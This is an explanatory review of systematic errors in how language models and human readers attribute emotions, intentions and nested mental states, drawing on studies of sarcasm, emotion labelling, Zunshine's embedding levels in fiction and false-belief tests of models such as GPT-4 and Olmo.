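# Systematic errors in how language models attribute emotions and intentions to people

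## What does it mean for a model to misread a person systematically?

A student who posts "I love morning classes" may be expressing joy or, if the post is sarcastic, annoyance, and the words alone don't show which. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how little a text can reveal about its writer's feelings. Friends who know the student's habits will probably interpret the post correctly, while a stranger has to guess. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are usually in the stranger's position. They guess at people's feelings whenever they answer a complaint, advise someone on a quarrel or sort messages by mood, and researchers have begun to ask whether the wrong guesses follow patterns.

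*Mental-state attribution* is inferring what someone feels, believes, wants or intends from what they say or do. Psychologists call the capacity for it *theory of mind*. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, write it as a mapping, A → M, from the actions A that an observer sees to the mental states M that caused them. A model misreads a person when it infers the wrong M, regardless of whether it uses the same process as a person would.

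M can cover several mental states at once. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of seven, including emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions. The student's belief is what the student takes to be true, such as that the class starts at eight. The desire is what the student would like, perhaps a later start. The emotion is what the student feels, here annoyance. The intention is what the student means to do, including what the post is meant to achieve, such as making friends laugh or shaming the department into changing the timetable. A model can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, recognizing the student's annoyance at an early class isn't enough to tell whether the student wants a later class, a better teacher or just some sympathy.

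Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. Tracking what a character in a novel feels makes it easier to predict how the character will answer an insult, so a model may learn to attribute mental states to some degree from prediction alone. At this point the model can continue text but does not yet answer people usefully. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which they train the model on examples of good answers and then let it produce its own, often for a second model to score. This *reward model* has typically learned its scores from people who compared pairs of answers and picked the better one, and training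 shifts the first model towards answers that score well. Either stage could bias how a model reads people. The text contains what people wrote about feelings, which is not quite the same as what they felt, and the people comparing answers may prefer those that interpret everyone charitably.

### Noise and systematic error

Every reader makes mistakes about other people, and counting them does not show what kind they are. Suppose we know how angry each of ten writers was, on a scale from 0 to 10, and two readers rate their messages for anger.

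| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual anger | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Reader A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Reader B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 |

Reader A is off by one to three points on every message, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Reader B scores every message exactly two points too high. A is slightly less accurate on individual messages, with an average error of 2.2 points against B's 2.0. But A's errors cancel out, so A's mean is correct. B's mean is two points too high, and scoring ten thousand more messages would not change that.

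Repeated readings of a single message behave the same way. Let b be the constant part of a reader's error and σ² the variance of the erratic part. The average of n independent readings has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. For A, if the ten misses above are typical, b is 0 and σ² is 5.4. For B, b is 2 and σ² is 0. The expected squared error of a single reading is therefore 5.4 for A and 4 for B. Averaging two of A's readings reduces it to 2.7 and averaging ten reduces it to 0.54, while B's stays at 4 for any n. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed in Jacobs' *Sound Judgment Turn Down the Noise* (2022), said that stepping on a bathroom scale ten times and taking the average reduces the noise but "will do nothing to bias".

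*Noise*, then, is the scatter that averaging removes. A *systematic error* is a misreading that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so averaging more readings does not remove it. It can be easy to overlook. Reader B puts the ten messages in exactly the right order, and a researcher who checked only the correlation between B's ratings and the truth would find it perfect. Wu and Dreher (2026) found something similar in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. Models given a story about a whistleblower broadly matched people's ranking of his character but credited him with kinder motives than people did. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found this pattern again in newer models.

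B's constant two-point error is the simplest kind of systematic error. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant or varies predictably when the measurement is repeated. Misreadings of people can vary predictably. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026), models mistook several different emotions for sadness. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), the classifiers missed more of the emotion when the writer was a man. Such an error can be zero on one group of messages and large on another, and an average over both will understate the error on the second group.

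Asking several models instead of one model several times helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and evidence indicates that they often are not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and the errors of more accurate models coincided more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for legal questions. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

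Forecasting data allow a rough calculation of how much correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors that correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single forecaster. Averaging three forecasters therefore cuts the variance by more than half when ρ is 0.2, but by only about 15% when ρ is 0.77. Adding more models at that correlation could not cut it by more than 23%.

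The one comparable figure for emotion is consistent with the findings from law and forecasting. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models judging which emotion a passage expressed were unanimous on 85.2% of the passages, but their majority verdict matched that of three human readers on only 58.1%. The match rose to 65.8% where the models were unanimous, so their agreement is some evidence that they are reading a passage as people do, but much weaker evidence than it appears. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that judge other models' output, where adding judges addresses the variance among them but not the biases they share. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman pointed out a further problem in human groups, whose members grow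 more confident in a mistake when they find that others make it too.

### Three standards for calling a reading wrong

Anyone who knows about a systematic error can correct it, in B's case by subtracting two. But detecting the error requires a true value for comparison, and outside invented examples nobody can directly measure a stranger's anger. Researchers use three substitutes: people's own labels for their states (*self-reports*), the consensus of other readers, and what a story's writer has decided is true.

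Self-report and consensus can contradict each other. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for sarcastic tweets they had written, with an explanation of each. One user had thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing, and added "You did not disappoint!" The user explained that the writer had berated them in front of a large audience for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch, and that without sarcasm the tweet would have said the user was mad. If three readers who see only the tweet label it as gratitude, and a model does too, the model is right by the readers' consensus but, like the readers, wrong by the user's own account.

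The case is not isolated. Oprea and Magdy had three outside readers judge each tweet, and the majority recovered the writers' own labels with an F-score of 0.616. (The F-score combines the share of flagged tweets that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic tweets that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) Detection programs of the time reached 0.874 on older collections, whose labels came from hashtags or outside readers, but at best 0.364 on this one, which used the writers' labels. The difference between the two kinds of label is not an artefact of those weak programs, which are long obsolete. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected replies labelled by both their writers and outside readers, and their models did consistently better when trained and tested on the outside readers' labels. We would expect this if readers judge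 from the text, which a model also has, while writers draw on things they left out of it.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people chat with a human operator they believed was an automated customer-service agent. Three outside annotators who labeled the customers' emotions agreed with one another at 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the customers' own labels was 0.21. They labeled some customers who reported relief as grateful, presumably because those customers had typed a thank-you. Li and colleagues found a similar gap for social media posts, for both human readers and models.

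For emotions, self-report is often a better default standard than consensus, but self-reports can also be mistaken. Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked spurious, because nobody can verify from outside what an author felt. The customers in Labat and colleagues' study labelled their conversations afterwards, and Kahneman's research on memory suggests that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its end. A customer who got a refund in the last message may well remember less anger than they felt. Kahneman also thought that people enrolled in programmes to make them happier could not report honestly on the result "even if they try", and he proposed asking their friends. People are also reluctant to admit some motives, and few will volunteer that they reported a colleague out of spite.

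Consensus has problems too, because it depends on who is asked. Oprea and Magdy describe a test in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled for sarcasm. Annotators disagreed more across the two nationalities than within them. A majority label also hides disagreement. If six readers in ten see joy in "I love morning classes" and four see annoyance, the sentence is labelled joy, and a model that answers joy with complete certainty is scored as fully correct even though the readers were divided. For this reason, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares whole distributions of human and model judgments instead of single labels. Sometimes, though, consensus is the only standard available. An invented whistleblower has no feelings to report, so a reading of him can be "too kind" only in the sense that it is kinder than the readings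 people give.

A story can remove the doubt by stipulating the facts. In the Sally-Anne task, a classic test from child psychology, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The correct answer to where Sally will look is the table, because the story fixes what she saw and therefore what she believes. But this certainty comes from a narrow test. Hu and colleagues compare it to the mirror test for self-recognition, which a robot could pass if an engineer programmed it to raise an arm at the sight of a red dot. A model may pass Sally-Anne in some equally uninteresting way, especially if its developers have used published test items in training. Chen and colleagues note that many such tests rely on template stories in simplified language, and that they cover belief more than any other state. Tests emphasize belief because emotions don't follow from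 the facts of a story as strictly as beliefs follow from what a character has seen. An author can write that Sally is annoyed, but then the model only has to repeat it. If the author leaves it out, the answer again depends on what readers would infer.

### Character or circumstances

Human readers, who supply the consensus, also make systematic errors, and psychologists were studying these long before language models existed. The psychologist Fritz Heider set out the basis of *attribution theory* in his 1958 book, *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. In Heider's account, people explain behaviour either by something in the person, such as character or ability, or by something in the circumstances. They might think a colleague is late because he is selfish, or because he got stuck in traffic. The psychologist Lee Ross later gave the name *fundamental attribution error* to observers'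 tendency to put too much weight on character and too little on the situation.

People tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances instead, though psychologists dispute how strong and general this asymmetry is. Where it holds, it affects both self-report and consensus. The late colleague blames the road while the people waiting for him blame his character, so neither account is a neutral check on the other. A story could settle the matter by stating that the road was closed. Without such a statement, a model that had learned to agree perfectly with the people waiting would share their tendency to blame character, and comparing its answers with theirs would show no error.

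## How do readers work out mental states nested inside one another?

To understand a late colleague's apology, an observer may have to work out that he hopes the others think he meant to be on time. A mental state nested inside another is an *embedment*, and its *level* is the number of states in the chain. The level here is three, because the colleague has a hope about a thought about an intention. Fiction is full of such chains, so literary scholars and psychologists have used stories to study how people follow them. Their findings also matter for judging models, because the consensus of human readers is often the only available standard for what a character feels or wants.

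### Fiction and the third level

In *The Secret Life of Literature*, the literary scholar Lisa Zunshine (2022) argues that novels, plays and narrative poems cannot work without mental states nested at least three levels deep. Her main example is Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him for a turn. To follow the trick, a reader must understand that Tom doesn't want his friends to realise that he hates the job, not only that they think he likes it. Everyday life mostly requires fewer levels. When a neighbour walks towards his car, it is enough to assume that he wants to go somewhere. Third-level situations do come up in family quarrels or faculty meetings, but in fiction they are so common that Zunshine considers finding one unremarkable.

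Twain states little of this outright, and readers infer it from what the boys do. They also infer mental states from style. In *Style Brings in Mental States*, Zunshine (2011) finds at least three nested states in a line from *Moby-Dick*, "Once more. Say you are in the country", although no word in it names a thought or feeling. The narrator wants his readers to drop whatever they were thinking about and imagine the place he has in mind. All three states are lost if a study guide says only that Ishmael is now talking about the country. In Zunshine's view, popular fiction tends to spell out what its characters think, while the books taught in literature courses leave more unstated and often involve the minds of the narrator and the reader as well.

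Zunshine argues mainly from examples, and the chains of mental states she describes are her own paraphrases. A critic could put "the author wants the reader to know that" in front of any sentence and gain two levels. To prevent this, she counts an extra level only if understanding the passage depends on it. Readers need to recognise Twain's intentions to enjoy the irony when he calls Tom a retired artist, but not to follow the plan about the fence. The rule is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. In *The Secret Life of Fiction*, Zunshine (2015) also accepts that nested states arise as people read and that their content differs between readers. This makes the general claim about fiction hard to refute. The number of levels in a single sentence is easier to test, because two people can count them separately and compare.

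### Counting the levels

Suppose Nadia arrives two hours late for Owen's birthday dinner. From level 2 on, each sentence below describes someone's mental state about the one in the row above.

| Level | Sentence | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nadia arrived at ten. | none |
| 1 | Owen was annoyed. | annoyed |
| 2 | Nadia realised that Owen was annoyed. | realised, annoyed |
| 3 | Owen wanted Nadia to realise that he was annoyed. | wanted, realise, annoyed |
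| 4 | Nadia suspected that Owen wanted her to realise that he was annoyed. | suspected, wanted, realise, annoyed |

The level is the length of the longest chain of nested states, which can be smaller than the number of words for mental states. "Nadia realised that Owen was annoyed and that Priya was bored" names three states but only reaches level 2, because neither the annoyance nor the boredom is nested inside the other. The nested states can all belong to one person, so Owen being ashamed of having been annoyed is also level 2. A state that a group shares, such as a jury's shock, counts once.

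Grammatical nesting is different from the nesting of mental states. "The cake that the baker who lives upstairs delivered had collapsed" has one clause inside another inside a third, but it is at level 0 because nobody in it thinks or feels anything. "Nadia noticed Owen's annoyance" is at level 2, although it has only one clause. The two kinds of nesting often occur together, as in "she thought that he knew", so an experiment on one can easily end up measuring the other.

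Mental states are harder to count when the text doesn't state them. The sentence "When Nadia finally came in, Owen looked at the clock and said the soup had been excellent" contains no verb of thinking or feeling, but most readers will gather that Owen wants Nadia to realise that he is annoyed, which is level 3.

### Reading time and comprehension

Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2012), in *Theory of Mind and embedding of perspective*, tested whether the level of nesting affects readers. They used 84 short vignettes, seven for each combination of a level from 0 to 5 and a cast of one or three people. Every vignette had 350 letters and punctuation marks, so length could not explain differences in reading time. Sixteen young adults read the vignettes a few words at a time on a screen. Each key press revealed the next few words and hid the previous ones, so nobody could go back. A yes/no question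 followed each vignette.

Readers were fastest at level 1, generally slowed as the level rose, and were slowest at level 5. But level 0 vignettes, which contain no mental states, took about as long as those at level 4. The researchers suspect that people organise information around other people, which would make the facts in a text without minds harder to organise. They concede that the level 0 vignettes may simply have contained more information. This is plausible, since one of them is a recipe that lists five ingredients in a single sentence.

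The readers answered 84% of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell only at level 5. Whalen and colleagues caution against treating this drop as the limit of what people can follow, because they had trouble writing short yes/no questions that tested the fifth level and still had a clear answer. They found these questions harder themselves and admit that some of the answers were debatable. Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2015), in *Increases in Perspective Embedding Increase Reading Time Even with Typical Text Presentation*, repeated the study with 16 readers who could see each vignette whole. The pattern of reading times was much the same, and accuracy again dropped at level 5, even though these readers spent almost eight seconds longer on the level 5 vignettes than the first group had. The unusual display therefore did not cause the results, but the doubt about the questions remains because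 the researchers kept the same disputed answers.

The 2012 paper also describes the third level as a "sweet spot" for fiction, challenging but not too challenging. The experiments don't single out that level, because they measured speed and comprehension rather than enjoyment, and neither measure peaks at level 3. They support the looser claim that third-level text takes more effort than first-level text but readers still understand it.

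### Whether readers agree on the level

All of this assumes that the vignettes had their intended levels of embedding. To check, Whalen, Zunshine and colleagues (2016) trained 12 literature students for two hours and asked them to rate the level of all 387 sentences in the vignettes (*Validating judgments of perspective embedding*). The students matched the intended level exactly in about 74% of judgments and came within one level in about 94%.

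Overall, the students' ratings did not lean much in either direction: about 13% were too high and 10% too low. But the errors differed at the two ends of the scale. At level 0, a rating can only be too high. Near the top, the students gave lower ratings than intended to all three sentences that the researchers pick out for the widest disagreement, and the researchers largely came to agree with them. One of these sentences, about old wishes that no longer seem worth having, was meant to be at level 5. The students rated it 3.17 on average, and the researchers now think it is at level 3 or 4. Some of the material behind the drop at level 5 may therefore have belonged at a lower level.

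The disagreements at level 0 show how readers find mental states where the writer intended none. The first draft of a vignette about a motorcycle trip compared the seat to a magic carpet and ended by calling motorcycling high-speed meditation. Zunshine, who edited the vignettes, noticed that such comparisons added mental states, because they make readers wonder what the speaker wants them to notice. She asked her colleagues to make their writing duller. In the version the students read, the motorcycle "whizzed through space at 80 miles an hour". One student still rated the sentence at level 1, explaining that "whizzed" implies an observer, and two others gave it the same rating without explaining why. Another student found a mental state in the words "about" and "or so" in the recipe, perhaps because someone has to make an approximation. These readings are understandable. "Whizzed" does suggest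 how a motorcycle sounds to somebody, and readers differ over whether to count that implied listener.

Agreement was much lower on real fiction. On the first 12 sentences of Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the students matched the researchers' level in only 49.3% of judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, fell from an average of 0.71 on the vignettes to 0.30. The researchers put "Our father said we were both right" at level 0, but the most common student rating was 2. One student explained that in literature, speaking seems to count as thinking. The researchers saw two levels in a sentence about General Jackson and the narrator's ancestor, but the most common student rating was 0. Twelve sentences from one book give only a rough figure, and literature students are not typical readers. Zunshine reports that they sometimes saw more mental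 states in a sentence than lay readers did. Still, the result suggests that a model's disagreement with one reader's count for a passage of fiction is, alone, weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### How *Othello* carries five levels

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the general Othello promotes Cassio over Iago, who wants revenge. Iago stages a riot that costs Cassio his post, then advises him to ask Othello's wife, Desdemona, to plead for him. Meanwhile, he persuades Othello that she pleads because she loves Cassio. By the end of the second act, the audience has to understand that Iago wants Cassio to think that Desdemona means to convince Othello that Cassio never intended any harm. This is level 5, yet audiences have followed it for four centuries without obvious strain. A chapter of *The lazy mindreader* (Van Duijn, 2016), written with Sluiter and Verhagen, calls the same situation sixth-order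 because it counts the audience's own belief as the first.

People do badly at level 5 on strict tests. Earlier tests, in which people heard a story and judged statements about it, suggested that most adults manage four or five levels. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, found a flaw in these tests. One false statement had nine levels, and when they cut its chain short at every possible point, from either end, 14 of the 16 shorter statements were also false, so someone who lost track halfway would probably still have answered correctly. The researchers wrote new tasks in which following only part of the chain was much more likely to produce a wrong answer, and accuracy at level 5 fell from 80% to 17%. In a second study it was 15%, and it rose to 45% when they offered large bonuses, encouraged people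 to take their time and taught them a strategy. The vignette experiments also used yes/no questions, so some correct answers there may have come from readers who had lost a level.

Wilson and colleagues use a game of hide-and-seek to show why working out nested mental states is so hard. With two players and two hiding places, a spectator who considers only what each player thinks must keep four possibilities in mind. Each further level doubles the number, because for every possibility the other player may be thinking of either place. In general, A players, L places and R levels give AL × (AL − L)^(R−1) possibilities. With two places and five levels, that is 64 possibilities for two players and 1,536 for three.

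Van Duijn and his co-authors think that audiences cope with *Othello* because the play never asks them to process the chain in one piece. No sentence in it contains more than three nested states. Such sentences are rare elsewhere too. In a collection of ten million words of spoken Dutch, a tenth of it fiction read aloud, the researchers found fewer than five sentences with three nested clauses of thinking or saying, and none with four. Beyond two or three levels, they argue, narrative takes over from grammar. They describe six techniques:

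- *Characterisation* gives each mind a name and a growing set of traits, which makes it easier to recall who thinks what.
- *Viewpoint alternation* lets the audience see events through one character's eyes and then another's. When Iago pretends to testify against Cassio reluctantly, the audience knows what Iago is after and can also see why Othello believes him.
- *Framing* draws on familiar situations that come with ready-made intentions. Anyone who knows what adultery is knows that the lovers don't want the husband to find out.
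- *Episodic structuring* divides the plot into scenes that each update only a few minds. A later scene can then refer back to an earlier one as a unit.
- *Time management* controls the order and pace of events. The action moves so fast that Iago's victims have no chance to compare notes, so their false beliefs survive from scene to scene.
- *Redundancy* repeats what matters. The audience hears of or sees Cassio's appeal to Desdemona five times.

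The researchers base this on analysing a text, and they propose testing it by rewriting stories with one technique changed at a time. They also suspect that earlier tests underestimated people, because the questions were harder to parse than the stories. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the same line of tests overestimated them. The two criticisms are compatible if following a plot that can be summarised at level 5 is different from reasoning through five levels on demand. Zunshine also allows for this, noting that a reader's thinking may not be structured as a chain at all. In that case, the level describes the situation in the story, and how hard it is to understand depends heavily on how the author tells it.

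The same aids can mislead. Iago gets Othello to see a friendship as an affair. Othello then interprets Desdemona's pleas for Cassio fluently and consistently, but always wrongly, because he assumes the intentions that go with an affair.

### Characters who read minds better than others

Novelists often make one character better than the rest at following what others think. In Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*, Julia is miserable because she knows that Henry Crawford prefers her sister. Fanny Price, a poor relation living in the same house, sees this and pities her, while Julia shows no comparable awareness of Fanny. Zunshine connects the pattern with research suggesting that people in weaker social positions read others more actively and perceptively, even when an experimenter has merely assigned them a subordinate role. In a review of Zunshine's book, Suzanne Keen points out that other novels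 reverse this, making high-status characters perceptive and lower-class ones obtuse. A reader who learned about people from such novels might expect a servant to have less complicated thoughts than an employer.

In a later essay, *Don't Be Too Good at Reading Other People's Minds*, Zunshine discusses films, including *The Lives of Others*, with scenes that overturn such a hierarchy and give more characters access to other people's minds.

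A reader can follow many levels of nested mental states and still be wrong about them. The heroine of Austen's *Emma* constantly reasons about who loves whom and who knows it, and she keeps getting it wrong. An elaborate account of what a stranger thinks others think shows that a reader or a model can reason through several levels, but is little evidence that they are right.

### Four ways to misread a nested state

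Readers can misread nested states in at least four ways, all of them possible with Owen's remark about the soup. The simplest is to miss an unstated state and conclude that Owen liked the soup. According to Zunshine, students work harder to find implied states in a book they read for a literature course, while readers who expect little of a text may try less hard to infer what its characters think. If so, they will miss more implied states in science fiction, say, than in a classic, and their error will always be to attribute too few.

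Readers can also add a mental state the writer did not put there, for instance by deciding that Nadia came late to punish Owen. The students who inferred an observer from the word "whizzed" did this on a small scale. Training in literature seems to encourage it, as do familiar situations like the one that misled Othello, because they suggest motives before there is any evidence for them.

Assigning a state to the wrong person is easier to overlook. The word "finally" in "When Nadia finally came in" expresses impatience, which may be Owen's or the narrator's. If it is the narrator's, the narrator is blaming Nadia for being late, but if it is Owen's, we learn only how he feels. E. M. Forster's *Howards End* contains the question "Ought Margaret to know what Helen knew the Basts to know?" Out of context it looks like the narrator's serious concern, but Zunshine shows that in context it reflects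 the boredom of Tibby, a young man who dislikes such conversations. The students' ratings could not reveal this mistake, because a reader who assigns the right states to the wrong people still counts the right number. The students could add comments, but they did so in only 44 of 1,008 responses to the vignettes. Whalen and colleagues suggest that future raters mark the words that introduce each state, which would show which states a reader counted but not whom the reader assigned them to.

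The remaining mistake is to lose a level, as many people presumably did on the stricter tests by Wilson and colleagues. A reader who does this can mistake a pretence for a fact. In *Emma*, Frank Churchill wants onlookers to think that he is interested in Emma, so that nobody will suspect his engagement to someone else. An onlooker who drops the outer two levels believes that Frank is interested in Emma, as Frank hoped. Losing a level in Owen's case would also change what Nadia should do. A friend who saw only that Owen was annoyed might advise her to spare his feelings by pretending not to notice, even though he made the remark so that she would notice.

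## Can models follow nested mental states in a story?

The Sally-Anne task is the best-known *false-belief test*, a story about a character whose belief is out of date. In another such test, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves it to the fridge to chill. When David comes home and wants to serve the wine, he will look in the garage. A reader who says he will look in the fridge has confused their own knowledge with David's.

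A small change to the story adds levels of nested mental states. David now comes back early, sees Marta through the kitchen window as she moves the wine, and can tell that she hasn't noticed him.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the wine? | fridge |
| 1 | Where does David think the wine is? | fridge |
| 2 | Where does Marta think David thinks it is? | garage |
| 3 | Where does David think Marta thinks he thinks it is? | garage |

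Psychologists call the questions at levels 1, 2 and 3 first-, second- and third-order questions. A reader who ignores the outermost thought at level 2 wrongly answers "the fridge". A reader who does the same at level 3 answers the level 2 question instead, which happens to have the same answer. Wilson and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in earlier tests of people.

### GPT-4 and a crowd of adults

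*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a large sample of adults. The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, about topics such as workplace competition and marital infidelity, and 20 true-or-false statements for each. Ten statements per story concern the characters' mental states, with one true and one false at each "order" from 2 to 6. The other ten check comprehension of plain facts. The researchers class the usual false-belief question as order 2, apparently because they count the reader's thought about the character as the first. If so, their order 6 is level 5 here, about as deep as the plot of *Othello*.

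The researchers collected 29,259 responses in the UK, each from someone who read one story and judged one statement. They tested the models by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about mental states for the two best models.

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
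| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 |

Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at order 6, but their own significance test found no reliable difference there. At order 5, people did reliably better than GPT-4. Each percentage comes from only 14 statements, put in four slightly different ways, so GPT-4's lead at order 6 is 52 correct answers out of 56, against 46 for people. The small number of statements may also explain why people did better at order 5 than at order 4. Street and colleagues suggest that a different mental process might take over at order 5. A few awkward statements at order 4 would produce the same pattern, although the researchers looked for peculiarities there and found none.

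Street and colleagues scored people by majority, counting them as right about a statement if most of those who saw it were right. About 50 people judged each statement in each condition. If each of them independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. So GPT-4 roughly matched a crowd, which is harder than matching a typical person. The crowd's remaining errors are also mostly not random. In 10 of the 56 cases at order 6, most people gave the same wrong answer, unless the answer key itself was debatable.

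The weaker models made cruder errors. LaMDA answered "true" to everything. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when offered "true or false", but only 47% of the time when offered "false or true". GPT-4's answers did not change with the order of the options. In a preprint of the same work, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) credited the best models with "a generalised capacity for ToM", a phrase they dropped from the published abstract. The more modest published version fits the evidence better. GPT-4, which they queried around the start of 2024, could judge short statements about deeply nested mental states roughly as well as people could, but the format may have let both take shortcuts.

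### Good averages and one-sided errors

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave GPT-3 and human volunteers six psychology tasks, together called EPITOME. GPT-3 did significantly worse than people on nested mental states (73% against 85%) and false-belief stories (74% against 83%). It also did worse on a task about what listeners can conclude from the word "some", given how much the speaker has seen. The difference was not significant on the other three tasks, which asked why characters say things they don't mean, what the couple in a Hemingway story feel as they break up, and whether a remark is a request.

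The draw between people and GPT-3 on requests is misleading because the averages don't show that GPT-3 attributed the same intention to every speaker. "It's cold in here" is often a request to turn on the heater, but probably not if the speaker knows that the heater is broken. People took this into account to some extent and scored about 62%. GPT-3 interpreted every remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, and scored 50% because that was the right answer half the time.

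People stayed above chance through all seven levels of nested mental states that Jones and colleagues tested, while GPT-3 was no better than chance beyond level 5. GPT-3 showed no such drop on control questions about equally nested relations that did not involve minds, such as who takes biology with whose sister, so the length of the chain alone does not explain the failure. GPT-3 is obsolete and its scores are not evidence about current models, but the same kinds of failure appear in later work.

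A model's bias can make it look skilled at tracking what characters know. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on several tests, including one on faux pas. In a faux pas story, a character says something hurtful without knowing it, for example by insulting curtains that the listener has just bought. LLaMA2 did better than people at recognising that the speaker didn't know. But when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, possibly because it tended to attribute ignorance to everyone. GPT-4 did badly on the same test because it tended not to commit to the inference, even though it could make it.

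Other failures have little to do with reasoning about minds. In 2023, Ullman slightly changed false-belief stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by putting the object in a transparent container, but a later version of GPT-3 still answered as if the character were mistaken. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer work in which many of these errors disappeared once the researchers spelled out the physical implications, presumably including that people can see through glass. A model that misses such an implication will get the character's belief wrong even if it reasons perfectly about beliefs.

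### How the word "thinks" misleads models

Two studies from 2026 isolate an error that comes from a single verb. Both use 12 stories, including the one about the wine, with 16 versions of each. In half the versions David is out when Marta moves the wine, and in the other half he watches her. The last sentence either mentions David's belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or describes what he does ("David goes to get the wine from the"), and the model supplies the next word.

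The researchers compare the probabilities a model gives the two places using log₂(p(garage)/p(fridge)). If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.15, the result is 1. Any result above zero counts as an answer of "garage", which is correct if David was out and wrong if he watched.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed several open models through training, including Olmo 2 13B, a fairly small model whose developers published snapshots from many stages. The table shows how often this model favoured the object's old location (the garage in David's case) across all 12 stories, averaged over the snapshots. The percentages are recalculated from the paper's accuracy figures. A perfect reader would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom row.

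| What the character saw | Ending with "thinks" | Ending with an action |
|---|---|---|
| Was out during the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| Watched the move | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Changing what the character saw moves the answers in the right direction, by 18 percentage points with "thinks" and 8 without it. Changing the verb moves them by 38 points in the top row and 28 in the bottom row, so the verb has more than twice the effect of what the character saw. When David has watched Marta put the wine in the fridge and the sentence says that he "thinks", the model does no better than chance. A researcher who used only the standard false-belief test (top left) might conclude from the 67.5% score that the model usually understands that David is mistaken.

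The averages include snapshots from early in training, when the model had learned little. By the end of the first stage of training, the model did slightly better than chance when David was out and the sentence described an action, and post-training improved this case markedly. But the error with "thinks" remained, and it had appeared late in training, so it is not just an early error that more training corrects.

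Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on the same stories. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with about 83% for people. The word "thinks" made most models more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, and the effect was stronger in larger models. People showed the same effect, about as strongly as models in the middle of the range.

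People who agree that the wine is in the garage tend to say that David "knows" it is there, so "thinks" often hints that he is wrong. A model can learn this association from text, which may explain the error. The association becomes an error when the story has already established that David saw the wine go into the fridge. Outside tests, a model with this bias might assume that a user who writes "my sister thinks I'm avoiding her" means the sister is wrong, though the user hasn't said so. Neither study included the leading commercial models, so we can't tell whether they share the error. The trend among the models in the study suggests that size alone won't remove it.

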